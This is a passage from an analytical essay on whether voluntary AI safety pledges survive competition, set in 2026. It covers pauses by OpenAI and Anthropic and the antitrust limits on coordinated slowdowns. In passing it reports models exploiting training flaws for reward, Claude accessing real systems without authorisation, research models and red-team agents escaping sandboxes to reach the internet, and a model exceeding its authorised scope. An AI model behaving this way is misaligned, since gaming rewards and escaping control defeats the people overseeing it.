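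Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the letter, so it was not a revolt against management. The signatories disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing down might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter shows that many employees worry about the pace of development, but not that they would resign if their employer broke a pledge.

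Employees who raise safety concerns may also risk their jobs. Tomek Korbak, one of three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He believes he was dismissed for spending months raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI says it does not dismiss anyone for that reason, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Either way, if the dismissals make other employees more cautious about speaking up, a broken pledge is less likely to be discovered.

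### The case that pledges will give way

Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying a model by two months would cost a developer $1 billion and reduce the chance of a $200 billion accident by one percentage point. The delay would be worthwhile for society because it would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the cost of an accident, waiting would save it just $200 million and leave it $800 million worse off. Customers, staff, investors and regulators would together have to make releasing the model early at least $800 million more expensive for the developer. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would contribute little to that.

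Researchers described this problem well before 2026. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models a race in which each team repeatedly chooses whether to take safety precautions. When the prize is close, a team that skips precautions can always beat teams that take them. In May 2024, just after the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued that voluntary commitments were insufficient because companies could break them without serious consequences.

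*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) found that pledges led to good outcomes in a short race if other developers or an institution punished those that broke them. Its model assumes that someone will impose this punishment, and frontier AI mostly lacks anyone who does. Courts might provide some of it. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that pledges can help set the standard of care in negligence cases, so a developer that ignored a common practice might have to pay damages after an accident.

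### Why developers slowed down in 2026

On this reasoning, a developer should rarely slow down alone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both did so several times in 2026:

| When | What the company did | What prompted it | Earlier pledge involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training | The model was exploiting flaws in its training to earn rewards | None cited |
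| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | It was finding faulty tasks faster than it could fix them | None cited |
| By 18 August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and the hacking abilities of its coming model, Astra | Partly, its Preparedness Framework |
| By 31 August | Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | None cited |
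| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | None cited |
| September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Unclear |

The August pause at OpenAI is the best evidence that a pledge made a difference. The company's Preparedness Framework already defined a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached that level. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the critical level, and then began monitoring all use of the model with tools. The attack and the threshold became urgent within weeks of each other, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework alone would have led to a pause.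 In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

OpenAI says the stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. But the pause covered only reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned ones stayed on hold.

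The new safeguards did not stop a research model from exploiting a configuration error in September. During the pause that followed, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that OpenAI had barred internet access for that training.

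The shelved release is harder to interpret. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a planned release could cost more than a short pause in training, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back a model that might misbehave while working for customers.

Anthropic took its first two steps before the summer's incidents became public. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that during the April freeze the company found problems in more than 10% of the training tasks it was using. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features for a time. In February it had dropped its formal promise to pause, so a company can slow down without such a promise. However, better training tasks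 also make better products, and this account of Anthropic's sacrifices is its own.

These pauses suggest that developers will bear costs when a danger is visible and threatens their own business. They are weaker evidence that a developer would wait for months because a framework required it, if its models seemed to be working well and competitors were moving ahead.

### Slowing down together

A joint slowdown could make a delay worthwhile for the developer. In the invented example, suppose $900 million of the $1 billion cost is business that rivals would take during the delay. If they all waited too, the delay would cost the developer only $100 million, less than the $200 million it would save itself by reducing the risk of an accident.

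Amodei (2026) called for something like this in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and that governments then seek a wider international agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four largest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Some of this support was thin, since Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right".

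The Sherman Act makes it risky for AI developers to agree on the pace of development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such an agreement as one to restrict output, which courts condemn automatically if it has no other purpose. Developers would be safer if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable. They can also let in outside evaluators without any agreement among themselves.

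Companies have little official guidance on which kinds of cooperation with competitors are legal. US agencies withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024 and had not replaced them when aicentral wrote.

Four AI chatbot subscribers have already filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the subscribers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow development, which they say would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They accept that safety may require slower progress but object to private companies agreeing on it among themselves. To win, they would have to prove the agreement existed. But the banking alliance closed without any court ruling against it, so the threat of litigation may be enough to discourage cooperation.

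Amodei hopes the government will mediate, or will waive the competition rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman says developers don't need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Suspicion is reasonable because a shared limit could protect today's leaders from smaller rivals.

A law imposing the same limits on every developer would avoid much of the competition problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a private bargain. It would also stop rivals from gaining an advantage by ignoring the limits. The Trump administration has so far rejected the idea.
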